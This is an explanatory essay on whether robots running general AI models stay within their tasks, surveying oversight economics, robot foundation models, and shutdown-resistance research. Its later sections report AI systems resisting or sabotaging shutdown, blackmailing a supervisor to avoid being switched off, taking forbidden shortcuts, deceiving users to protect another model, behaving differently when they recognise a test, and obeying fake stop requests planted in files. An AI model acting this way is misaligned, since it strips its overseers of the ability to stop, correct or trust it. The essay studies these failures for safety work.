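**chance of a mistake × share of mistakes caught × cost of a mistake > cost of the check**

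Suppose the 5-cent check catches 80 percent of mistakes. If the robot makes one mistake in 100 tasks and each mistake costs $10, the check saves an average of 8 cents per task and is worth keeping. If better software cuts mistakes to one in 1,000 tasks, the check saves less than a cent, and the owner has a reason to drop it. At that lower rate, the check would still save 80 cents per task if each mistake cost $1,000.

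We should therefore expect people to disappear first from cheap, reliable work and to stay longest where a mistake could ruin the company. Taxi companies fit this pattern, since they still pay for human assistants even though their cars handle most situations alone. But a company counts only the costs it has to pay. If one of its cars delays an ambulance, the patient may be harmed without the company paying anything, unless the law requires it to.

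People may also get worse at checking as machines improve. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that overseers keep their skill only through practice, and that AI is taking over the work that gave them practice. If overseers caught only 20 percent of mistakes instead of 80 percent, the check in the first case above would save 2 cents instead of 8 and would no longer be worth its cost.

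Chess went through this change early. In "advanced chess", where each player has a chess program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mostly chose between moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because their opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

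Human advice can also cause mistakes on the road. The office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The companies had said that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

It therefore matters what a company means when it says people are in control. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that rules requiring "human oversight" may not distinguish oversight from control. For example, a robot's owner could employ someone to read its logs every week and call this oversight, even if nobody could stop the robot between reviews.

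### Would well-meaning agents be a better aim?

In 2026, critics such as the OpenAI employee known as roon argued that tool AI will lose in the market. One response is to aim instead for well-meaning agents, which would choose their own actions but care about people.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage Gwern quotes, Bostrom gave a different reason for preferring agents. A tool versatile enough to replace a superintelligent agent might need a very powerful search process. That search could produce a plan to acquire more computers and remove the people who might interrupt it. If a tool may behave like an agent anyway, Bostrom argued, programmers would do better to design it as one from the start, because they could then more easily see what determines its behaviour.

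Well-meaning agents would also have an advantage over obedient robots if a dictator owned them, because the agents might refuse to fire on a crowd.

However, the evidence so far shows competition driving out only robots that wait for a person's permission. It doesn't necessarily favour robots with goals beyond their task. Taxi companies have stopped having a person approve each decision, but their cars still only drive passengers around. Customers pay for the ride, and a car with wider aims wouldn't get them to their destination any sooner.

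Competition could also weaken an agent's good intentions. Suppose two companies deliver groceries by robot, and one company's robots are 5 percent slower because they refuse to block wheelchair ramps. If customers care only about price and speed, that company has a reason to weaken its robots' concern for wheelchair users, just as it would have a reason to drop a six-second check. The argument that competition will eliminate tools therefore applies to conscientious agents too, unless something protects them from the same pressure.

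Competition may push people out of the loop because customers value good judgement. A family might pay more for a home robot that notices when a child is in danger, whatever job it is doing at the time. Such a robot's duties are hard to list as bounded tasks, so the case for a well-meaning agent is stronger in a home than in a parcel centre. A simpler design would have the robot stop and call an adult, which would take up a parent's time only when something seemed wrong.

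## Can a robot be narrow if the model inside it is general?

A tool-like robot that only folds towels may run on software with abilities that the job never uses. Its maker may have started with a neural network that had already learned hundreds of other jobs, then trained it to fold towels.

### From fixed paths to robot foundation models

Most factory robots still follow scripts, as the welding arm does, so their programs contain nothing but the job.

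Scripts fail when the objects vary, so engineers may instead train a neural network for the task. In a common method called behaviour cloning, a person steers the robot through the task by remote control, hundreds or thousands of times. The network learns to produce the movements the person made when the cameras showed similar scenes. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM team, 2025) says these networks can cope with soft or transparent objects but remain brittle when the task or the surroundings change.

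A robot foundation model is a large neural network that learns from broad data before its makers adapt it to control robots. Epoch AI found that every leading company working on the hardest household and factory tasks starts from such a model instead of training a new network for each task.

Even a narrow job can require a general model, as Amazon's warehouse arms show. *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (Zhong, 2026) describes an arm called Robin that lifts parcels out of a heap. Amazon trained Robin's software on records of real grasps to predict which grip would hold, and this raised the arm's success rate from 92.28 to 93.73 percent. Another arm, Sparrow, handles loose goods, which vary far more than parcels. Amazon gave it a foundation model so that engineers could write fewer rules for individual products.

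### How a model turns pictures into movement

The Toyota team's model controls two arms above a table. It works like this:

1. Six cameras take pictures, and the robot reads the position of each hand and how far each gripper is open. The robot also gets one written instruction, such as to put a kiwi in the centre of the table.
2. A network called CLIP turns the pictures and the instruction into lists of numbers. CLIP had already learned to match pictures with captions, so it could recognise many everyday things before the team trained it on any robot data.
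3. Another network starts with random numbers and refines them, over several passes, into a planned movement.
4. The plan has 16 time steps with 20 numbers each. For each hand, three numbers give its position, six its orientation and one the width of the gripper.
5. The robot carries out the first eight steps, which takes 0.8 seconds, then looks again and makes a new plan.
6. A separate program converts the hand positions into joint movements and avoids collisions.

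To train the network in step 3, the team added random noise to movements from human demonstrations and had the network predict the noise. When the robot is working, each pass removes some of the predicted noise:

**new A = α × (A − γ × ε(O, A, k))**

A is the current version of the movement, O is what the robot observes, k is the pass number, and ε is the network's estimate of the noise. The schedule for adding noise sets α and γ.

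In these steps, the network produces movements like those people made in similar scenes. It doesn't compare possible futures to see which would best serve a goal, so the argument that a robot will resist being switched off doesn't apply to this network, however many tasks it has learned.

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, says of the models in Telexistence's shop robots, "They react, but they don't imagine." Newer models, such as NVIDIA's DreamZero, also predict what the robot's cameras will record next. A planner would need such predictions to pursue a goal, but they don't give the robot a goal.

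Some robots divide the work between a slow network and a fast one. In Figure AI's *Helix*, a vision-language model (a network that handles both pictures and text) interprets the scene and the instruction, then passes its result to a smaller network that sends motor commands 200 times a second. According to a summary of *Helix*, the large network runs seven to nine times a second and has 7 billion adjustable numbers, compared with 80 million in the small one. The first version moved only the upper body. Figure AI's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a successor that controls every joint and adds cameras in the palms and touch sensors in the fingertips.

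Companies can also have a separate language model plan the steps. Epoch AI reports that Figure AI has connected its robots to OpenAI's models for this purpose, and Elon Musk has said that the language model Grok will coordinate Tesla's Optimus robots. If someone asks such a robot to clear the table, the language model might list the plates, cups and leftovers, and the motor network would handle each one.

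### The Toyota trials

The Toyota team trained its model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. The team collected around 545 of those hours itself, covering 532 tasks, and took the rest from public collections. Where a public recording had no instruction, the team filled in "do something useful". The team then compared this broad model, versions of it given extra training on one task, and networks trained on one task only.

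The evaluation included 1,800 trials on real robots and over 47,000 in simulation. The people judging the real trials didn't know which network was controlling the robot. The networks were tested in random order, each with the same starting arrangement of objects. The tasks ranged from turning a mug the right way up to coring and slicing an apple.

Overall, the tuned versions of the broad model beat the single-task networks, especially in unfamiliar conditions. In simulation, the team tested 16 tasks that the broad model had already practised. The tuned versions were clearly better on 3 of them in ordinary conditions, and on 10 when the team changed things like lighting and colours. They also needed only a third to a fifth as many demonstrations to do equally well. In setting a breakfast table, a version tuned on 15 percent of the demonstrations outperformed a single-task network that trained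 on all of them but never finished the job.

The broad model did less well without tuning. It roughly matched the single-task networks in simulation but did worse on real robots in ordinary conditions. So the trials support broad training followed by narrow tuning, but not using one untuned model for every task.

The team made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50 percent, so the results don't show how reliable a finished product would be. The team later found that it had scaled some of the training data wrongly. A smaller check suggested that the error made little difference in ordinary conditions but lowered the broad model's performance in unfamiliar ones.

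### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure AI tested its next model, Helix 2.5, in conditions closer to a customer's. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced in September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its humanoids to work there without new training. The robots had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold towels and put them in a basket, or make a bed. A trial succeeded only if the robot finished the whole chore, and failed if a person had to step in for safety.

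The company compared two versions of the model with the same design and the same training on the chores. One had first trained on Index, a large dataset of human behaviour, and the other had not. Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, gives the counts:

| Chore | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying toys | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
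| Making the bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure AI's own text gives the last figure as 9 percent, though the counts come to 8.3.

The gap is smaller when measured per toy. Suppose there are 14 toys and the robot puts each one away with probability *q*, independently of the others, so that it finishes the chore with probability *q*¹⁴. A 40 percent completion rate then implies that *q* is about 94 percent, and a 5 percent rate implies about 81 percent. By this estimate, training on Index cut failures per toy from 19 percent to 6 percent, which made the robot eight times as likely to finish.

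凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) says the evaluation was blind. Index also consisted mostly of other activities, with none of the three chores making up more than 1.90 percent of it, according to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. Figure AI also trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, up to eight times the smallest amount. The models got steadily better at predicting the robot's next movement with each doubling, but this doesn't show how much more often they would succeed at chores such as making a bed.

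Figure AI ran this test on its own product. The homes and objects were new to the robots, but the company had already trained a separate version of the model for each chore in other places, so the test used three specialized versions of one model. Salvador (2026) points out in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that 56 percent is still too low for everyday chores, and Figure AI says it hasn't solved general humanoid robotics.

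### What runs commercial robots today

Few working robots need anything like Helix. Epoch AI says that the tasks robots do commercially, such as warehouse picking and delivery, are simpler, and purpose-built systems already do them well. Most of Amazon's more than one million robots move goods around, and only a few thousand are arms that pick up products or parcels.

Purpose-built arms have trouble with variety too. Zhong reports that between January and March 2025, Amazon's Vulcan arm succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts (90.9 percent) to take an item from a shelf, well below the 99 percent or more that roboticists gave Epoch AI for warehouse robots in general. People also had to take over about 19.4 percent of requests because Vulcan's software couldn't find a workable plan. If those requests are not among the 5,157 attempts, Vulcan completed only about 73 percent of all requests. Each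 request it can't complete may send a whole shelf on an extra trip to a person, so Amazon has a good reason to try broader models.

A foundation model can be narrow too. Amazon trained its DeepFleet model on millions of hours of data from its warehouses to predict the traffic of mobile robots. Ambi Robotics trained its PRIME-1 model on 20 million images from its own robots in working warehouses, and uses it to pick packages and check quality. Both models learned from large datasets, but neither had any obvious way to learn about cooking or chemistry.

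### Does tuning remove the general ability?

A general model could become narrow in practice if its makers tune it for one job. One robot in Epoch AI's survey unlocks a door with a key, but it turns the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole. This suggests that its makers trained it on that lock. Such a robot may be unable to open other locks, even if it runs on a foundation model.

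Networks can also lose old abilities when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The Toyota team lists it among the unsolved problems in making general-purpose robots. Someone who wanted the robot to stay narrow would welcome forgetting but couldn't count on it. The Toyota team froze the part of CLIP that processes instructions while training its model, so that part kept everything it had learned from captions. The single-task networks had the same design, so presumably they contained CLIP too.

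How much general knowledge tuning can remove depends on the robot's design. Helix 02 started from a vision-language model, but Figure AI started Helix 2.5 from random weights and pretrained it only on Index. Helix 2.5 may therefore have learned a lot about how people handle things and very little about, say, history or computer security. Isaac 0.5, an open model from Perceptron, takes the opposite approach, using a single network to understand video, reason and control robots. Perceptron trained it on 35 types of robot body. In designs where a separate language model plans the steps, tuning the motor network doesn't affect the planner's knowledge.

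A model that outputs only hand positions can't write an email or answer a question, so it has few ways to use general knowledge. But it can still do the wrong job. In simulation, the Toyota team's untuned model sometimes began a task nobody had asked for, and this became more common after the team cut the motionless opening moments from its training data. The model may have confused some tasks because their opening scenes looked alike, and it probably hadn't formed an aim of its own. Whatever the reason, a kitchen robot that picks up a knife when someone asked for a mug is dangerous. A network that had learned only to fold towels would have no other task to begin.

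Broad training also reduces the work needed to teach a robot a new job. In Figure AI's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, the model that had folded towels and sorted packages learned to load dishes with "no special-case engineering, just new data". If a single-task network needed 100 hours of demonstrations for a new job, the Toyota results suggest that a pretrained one would need about 20 to 33. A robot may therefore do only one job today because its owner hasn't yet had it trained for another.

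### Which limits can a buyer check?

A robot can be narrow in its body, its permitted actions, its training or its knowledge. Some of these limits are much easier to check than others.

| What is narrow | Meaning | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | The machine can physically do only a few things | Vulcan, which can hardly move from its spot | Measure its reach, strength and speed |
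| Permitted actions | The control software carries out only certain commands | A cart that drives only along marked aisles | Read the settings and try forbidden commands |
| Training | The model learned from data about one kind of job | PRIME-1, which learned from warehouse images | Ask for the maker's records |
| Knowledge | The model has few abilities beyond the job | A network that has only ever learned to fold towels | Test it on other things, though this can't prove that an ability is missing |

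A robot can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amazon unveiled a mobile warehouse robot that responds to conversational prompts. A humanoid with the same language software would have far fewer physical limits, so its owner would have to rely more on restricting what it is allowed to do.

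Those limits work best for places, speeds and forces. They are less useful for telling a good purpose from a bad one, because a robot could use the same movement to pour detergent into a dishwasher or into a pan of soup.

A buyer can't tell how a model was trained by inspecting its parameters, so the maker has to disclose it. The records should cover the broad training as well as the tuning. If Figure AI described only the towel-folding data, a buyer would know nothing about Index.

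Knowledge is the hardest to check. Suppose an inspector wants to know how often a robot starts a task that nobody requested. If the true rate is *q* per job, the chance of seeing no such mistake in *n* independent trials is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This falls below 5 percent when:

**n > 3 / q (approximately)**

After 300 trials without a mistake, the inspector can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials. At 1 in 10,000, a laundry robot that folds 2,200 towels a day would still make such a mistake about every five days. The trials also cover only the situations the inspector thought to include, and the Toyota robots did worse on most tasks when conditions changed.

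The maker can also replace the model through a software update after the inspection. The new model could give the robot broader knowledge, and the inspector would have to repeat the 30,000 trials. The update might also loosen the limits on permitted actions, unless those limits are in a separate device that the update can't change.

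## Could a robot that understands its own situation reason its way out of its role?

The general knowledge in a robot's model may include facts about the robot itself. A towel-folding robot with a language model inside might be able to describe what it is, who owns it and what the red button on its back does. The worry is that it could work out that it would fold more towels if nobody used the button to stop it, and then try to keep people from pressing it.

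### From a self-model to a jammed switch

The delivery robot that wedged a bolt under its off switch would have to get through five steps, which form a chain:

1. The robot represents itself. This takes a self-model, a representation of itself and its situation, including who runs it and what could stop it. A robot vacuum's map shows where the vacuum is, but it doesn't show an owner who might switch it off.
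2. It recognises that people can stop or change it. It has to connect a cause, such as a hand on the switch, with an effect on itself.
3. It recognises that stopping would affect its task. It needs an unfinished task and a prediction that runs past the shutdown, to the bolts still sitting in the storeroom.
4. It finds an action that would prevent this. Its search has to include the switch, or the person standing next to it, and not only aisles and benches.
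5. It takes that action. The benefit has to outweigh the cost, as in the inequality p × V > c, and something has to carry out the decision. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that when a language model's output resists shutdown, nothing happens until the surrounding program executes that output.

If any link is missing, the robot can't leave its role by this route. A language model can supply most of the first three links without anyone intending it, because it has learned from a huge amount of writing about machines, their owners and their off switches. Engineers also have good reasons to give robots better self-models, since a robot that doesn't know its own width can get stuck in doorways.

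### Dangerous plans from harmless questions

Karnofsky's tool was supposed to avoid all this by displaying a plan and leaving the action to a person. Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that displaying a plan is itself a complicated action. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full reason for the move is a tree of billions of possible continuations, which nobody can read. A planner that advises people on medicine or engineering would have to choose what to leave out. To choose well, it would need a model of the user and some way to score explanations by their effect on them.

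The scoring rule can then go wrong. Yudkowsky borrows a commenter's example, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner replies that the patient will soon die whatever happens, and that this answer is 99.999 percent reliable. The patient gives up and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Scoring the planner on how happy the user feels would instead reward it for persuading people to take drugs.

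Yudkowsky also doubted that a planner could be both simple and brilliant. Computer scientists took about 30 years to prove that 20 moves are always enough to solve a Rubik's Cube, and they had to invent new algorithms along the way. A planner that outdid them would have to do original research and write its own code, and its programmers couldn't easily predict which plans it would find. Yudkowsky argued that the English phrase "just make suggestions" is not a safe program, though he didn't say that any particular failure was certain.

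If engineers train a warehouse robot to get its requests approved quickly, it may learn to describe its plans in whatever way gets them approved.

Bostrom's warning about powerful search processes applies even to software that only answers questions, since more computers and fewer interruptions would help it find better answers.

Stuart Armstrong made a simpler argument in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose people ask a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with their resources. The tool is one of those resources, and may be the most capable one. For almost any goal, then, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal. The plan might do this implicitly, by arranging for people to always follow the tool's advice.

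A warehouse manager could easily get a plan like this. If the manager asks for the cheapest way to move bolts, the software might recommend that it drive the carts directly, with no dispatcher approving each trip. That could be good advice, and competition might push the manager to accept it.

One commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite "and stop" would not create an agent that carried on, because that would disobey the instruction. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still be to turn the tool into an agent. This seems right, but "want" in the title is too strong, because the tool doesn't need any wish to be an agent. The plan scores well because the tool is useful, and a person who notices what the plan involves can still turn it down.

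Training could also produce a planner that nobody designed. Suppose engineers reward a robot for bringing bolts to a bench, and in every training room the bench stands under the brightest lamp. The robot might learn to plan routes to bright lamps. It would look obedient until someone moved a lamp. AI researchers use the term mesa-optimisation for cases where the search for a network that scores well produces a network that itself searches for ways to reach its own goal. Such a robot could have a reason to resist shutdown even after delivering the last bolt, because its goal would be to reach bright lamps rather than to deliver bolts.

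### Thirteen language models and a shutdown script

Researchers have tested the later steps in the chain mostly on language models working in a computer terminal. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The models had to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

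Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67 percent when it was told to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its current task. The rate dropped to 2 percent only when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction."

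The instruction's placement mattered as well as its wording. Developers normally put their most important rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a user doesn't see. Schlatter and colleagues found that models were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction there than in the user's message. In the worst case, a model interfered with shutdown in 97 percent of runs despite an explicit instruction not to.

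The experiment provided the first two links, because the models were told that their machine would shut down. They then had to work out how the shutdown would affect the maths problems, find a way to prevent it, and act.

In a different experiment, fictional emails let Anthropic's Claude 4 infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5pm. According to Thorstad, the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. It found the fourth link itself, since nobody had told it that the affair was useful.

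### A red button for a robot dog

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes the experiment closest to a working robot, which used a patrolling robot dog. The room contained a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN" that, when pressed, would shut the robot down on its next action. The language model could see when a person pressed the button.

The model interfered with the shutdown in 3 out of 10 trials on the physical dog and in 52 out of 100 in simulation. With only 10 physical trials, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so the model may have been just as likely to interfere on the physical dog as in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made interference less common in simulation but didn't end it.

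This goes beyond the maths experiments because the model had to recognise a hand on a button as a threat to its patrol. But it doesn't show that a robot's body makes resistance more likely. Palisade also chose a task with no natural end and left the shutdown mechanism within the model's reach. A household robot's makers could give it tasks that end and keep the shutdown mechanism out of its reach.

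### What happened when the instructions were clear

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a less alarming explanation. Researchers there built a similar maths environment and ran it 1,000 times under each set of instructions with the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On its third request for a problem, the model received a warning that the next request would shut it down. It had not yet submitted its answers, so allowing the shutdown would mean failing the task.

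| Conditions | Runs in which the model allowed the shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| A warning that a shutdown message may come, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| An instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same instruction, plus news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

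Google DeepMind counted a run as compliant only if the model went straight to the next problem. Even trying to hand in the answers early was a failure, so the 7 percent figure doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the other 93 percent of runs. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied in all 500 runs under the clarified instructions.

In the last row of the table, the models behaved as if their only goal was to finish the task. A model with that goal would have no reason to resist shutdown after finishing, because it would lose nothing by being shut down (V would be zero). A model that wanted to survive for its own sake would still have as much reason to resist as before. The models' written reasoning also fitted the goal of finishing. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after a warning, it wrote that it needed to complete its main task or avoid losing its progress.

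Google DeepMind therefore sees the results as evidence of accidents caused by unclear instructions, not of models with their own agenda. It doesn't rule out that the models mildly prefer to stay on, and it doesn't claim that its instructions would work elsewhere. Palisade's clarified instructions had not completely removed the behaviour, and the DeepMind researchers also found them less effective in their environment.

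The results of a small replication were consistent with both groups' findings. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 with DeepMind's.

One commenter on the DeepMind analysis argued that unclear instructions did not explain why the model resisted shutdown. In the commenter's view, the model recognized that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task, but gave more weight to an explicit order when it got one. Developers can add such an order for shutdown, but they can't list every harmful shortcut in advance. A reply from someone involved in the research distinguished resisting shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, which was enough to explain the results, from a general drive to survive that training might instil.

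The narrow kind is enough to cause problems in a tool-style robot. The bolt robot jammed its switch without any survival drive. A laundry robot's owners won't always have told it beforehand that "stop" takes priority over finishing the towels. A perfect test record still leaves some doubt, since 1,000 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent. If 10,000 households switched off their robots once a day, a rate of 0.3 percent would mean 30 refusals a day.

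### Do newer models resist less?

Newer models resist much less often, at least when they can check who is giving the order. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took records of AI systems doing programming work, inserted a request to stop, and watched what seven models did next. They varied the wording and timing of the request across 63,000 tests. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its real operator.

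Across three sets of tasks, the models failed to stop in 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 percent of tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 percent on all three. Grok 4.6 did nearly as well, though its predecessor, Grok 4, had failed to stop more often than any other model in the maths experiment.

The results were worse without the signature check. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files that the models read while working. In these cases, the correct response was to keep working. The table gives results for one of the three sets, jobs in a computer terminal.

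| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Fake requests obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Fable 5 looks perfectly obedient in one column but fairly disobedient in the next. Some of that disobedience may be sensible caution, because a model that stops whenever it reads an instruction to stop is easy to sabotage. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped for real requests, but it also stopped for 26 of the 32 fake ones. A delivery robot would face the same choice if a stranger shouted at it to stop. When a machine can injure people, stopping for a fake request usually does less harm than ignoring a real one.

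Distrust explains only some of the failures to stop. In tests on records of real programmers' work, about 61 percent of these failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. Some models wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. After a warning that it had used 95 percent of its budget and must stop, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

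In 77 percent of the failures in the tests without a signature check, the model just kept working, without refusing or asking for more time. This is milder than tampering with a shutdown script, because the operator can still cut the power. The tests also gave the model no way to stop the request from arriving. Every goal came from the prompt, so the tests can't show how a model would behave if training had given it a goal of its own.

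In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) studied when models break rules to get a job done. Each of their seven office-style tasks had an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, the model had to finish an analysis before its machine was due to be shut down for good, and could either request an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls. The ten models tested took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases, and the other eight models took a shortcut in roughly 2 percent of their runs.

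Blocking the approved procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical made no comparable difference. A robot could easily end up in the same position, for example if boxes fill the only aisle a cart is permitted to use. The cart then can't do its job without breaking a rule, so designers should make sure that giving up is always acceptable.

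*The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports on a study in which chatbots defied orders and deceived users when asked to delete another model. This behavior is harder to explain by an unfinished task. If a fleet of robots behaved this way, one robot might protect another from being switched off.

### Can the tests be trusted?

A low rate in a test may not mean a low rate in real use, because models increasingly recognise tests. In one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The British government's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026),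 the technical report behind that post, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

Chinese models can also recognise tests. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that they went from almost never doing so to nearly matching US models within a few months.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may not act any differently. But in its own audits, Anthropic found that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for not saying how the choices changed, or by how much.

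In a quick experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent when a line at the top of the prompt said that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The result is very tentative, according to peralice, and it concerns cheating rather than shutdown. If shutdown resistance followed the same pattern as Fable 5.2's cheating, a model that resisted in 1 percent of obvious tests might resist about 5 percent of the time when it was not obviously being tested.

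Suspicion can also make a model less compliant, since a model that thinks it is playing a game may resist shutdown more than it would if it believed the shutdown was real. Without a warning, Gemini 2.5 Pro wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33 percent of the runs where it failed to comply. With a warning, it failed in fewer runs but wondered this in 89 percent of them.

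An incident at the AI Security Institute suggests that bad behaviour matters even when a model thinks nothing is real. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often used unsound reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, and this applies to robots too, since a robot that mistakes a person for part of a simulation could kill them.

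Researchers can make tests harder to spot by building them from real work. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to rate how test-like their transcripts looked on a scale from 0 to 1. Tests based on real programmers' conversations scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for records of genuine use, while tests built on standard benchmarks scored at least 0.95. Nobody has a similar stock of records from robots in people's homes, so convincing tests of household robots will be harder to build.

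### Rebellion or excessive diligence?

Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* that the blackmail experiment and similar incidents have been misnamed, and that they show the limits of AI's general intelligence. A general intelligence would notice that its instructions had stopped making sense and ask what people really wanted. In their view, language models can't do this. The models continue whatever story they are placed in, and giving them a body wouldn't change that.

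Much of the evidence fits this reading. In the shutdown experiments, the models stuck to their role too closely and rarely tried to escape it. They finished maths problems, patrols and bug fixes after someone had told them to stop, though clearer orders usually reduced this behaviour.

Thorstad adds that the maths experiment was one study of one task and involved no significant harm, and that most of the trouble that remained once the models had clear instructions came from one model. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the experiment, but weaker reasons to trust a robot in ordinary work.

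The sceptical reading also understates how hard the problem is to fix. If models resist because they can't tell when a plan has become absurd, better instructions will help only in situations that someone anticipated. The person pressing the button gets the same result whether we call the robot rebellious or too diligent. The difference matters mainly for the repair, because unclear priorities call for better instructions and training, which might not remove a hidden aim.

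### Robots without a language model

Language models have now completed every step in the chain in experiments, first in computer terminals and then while steering a robot dog. The evidence for the middle steps is less direct because it comes from the reasons models write down, which may not be what drives their behavior. Other kinds of machines have completed fewer of the steps.

| System | Does it represent what could stop it? | Does it connect stopping with its task? | Has it acted to keep going? |
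|---|---|---|---|
| Welding arm | No | No | No |
| Motor network that imitates people | Nothing in its training calls for it | It doesn't compare possible futures | No reported case |
| Simple agents trained in a grid game | Only as a button that affects the game's length | In effect, through the coins they collect | Yes, in simulation |
| Planner for a bolt cart | Only if engineers include it | Yes, if it predicts interruptions | No reported case |
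| Language model steering a robot dog | Apparently | Apparently | Yes, in 3 of 10 physical trials |
| Language models doing computer work | Yes | Yes, in their written reasoning | Yes, though newer models do so less |

The third row refers to the ordinary coin-collecting agents in Cullen and colleagues' experiment, which prolong their game without a language model or anything most people would call understanding. So a language model isn't necessary, although it makes the first links much easier to get.

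A robot might even avoid shutdown without representing itself at all. Suppose a bolt cart's software records how long each trip takes and learns to avoid slow aisles. Workers often switch the cart off in aisle 6 because it blocks a fire door there. The software has no representation of workers, switches or fire doors, but it learns that trips through aisle 6 tend to end late or not at all. If it starts using aisle 7, which also has a fire door but nobody working nearby, the cart has escaped its supervisors through ordinary route planning. No link of the chain describes this, because the learning process produced the behavior that the robot would otherwise have had to reason its way to.

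That is a small and fixable problem, and a cart like this can't invent new ways to keep going when someone blocks the first. A language model might, so robots that combine the two kinds of software need more care. The language model in such a robot could form the first three links while it plans how to clear a table. How much further it could get depends on which commands it can send to the rest of the machine. If it can only choose between picking up a dish and putting it in the sink, it may be able to do very little about the red button, even if it knows exactly what the button does.

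## How can a robot be built to stay within its task?

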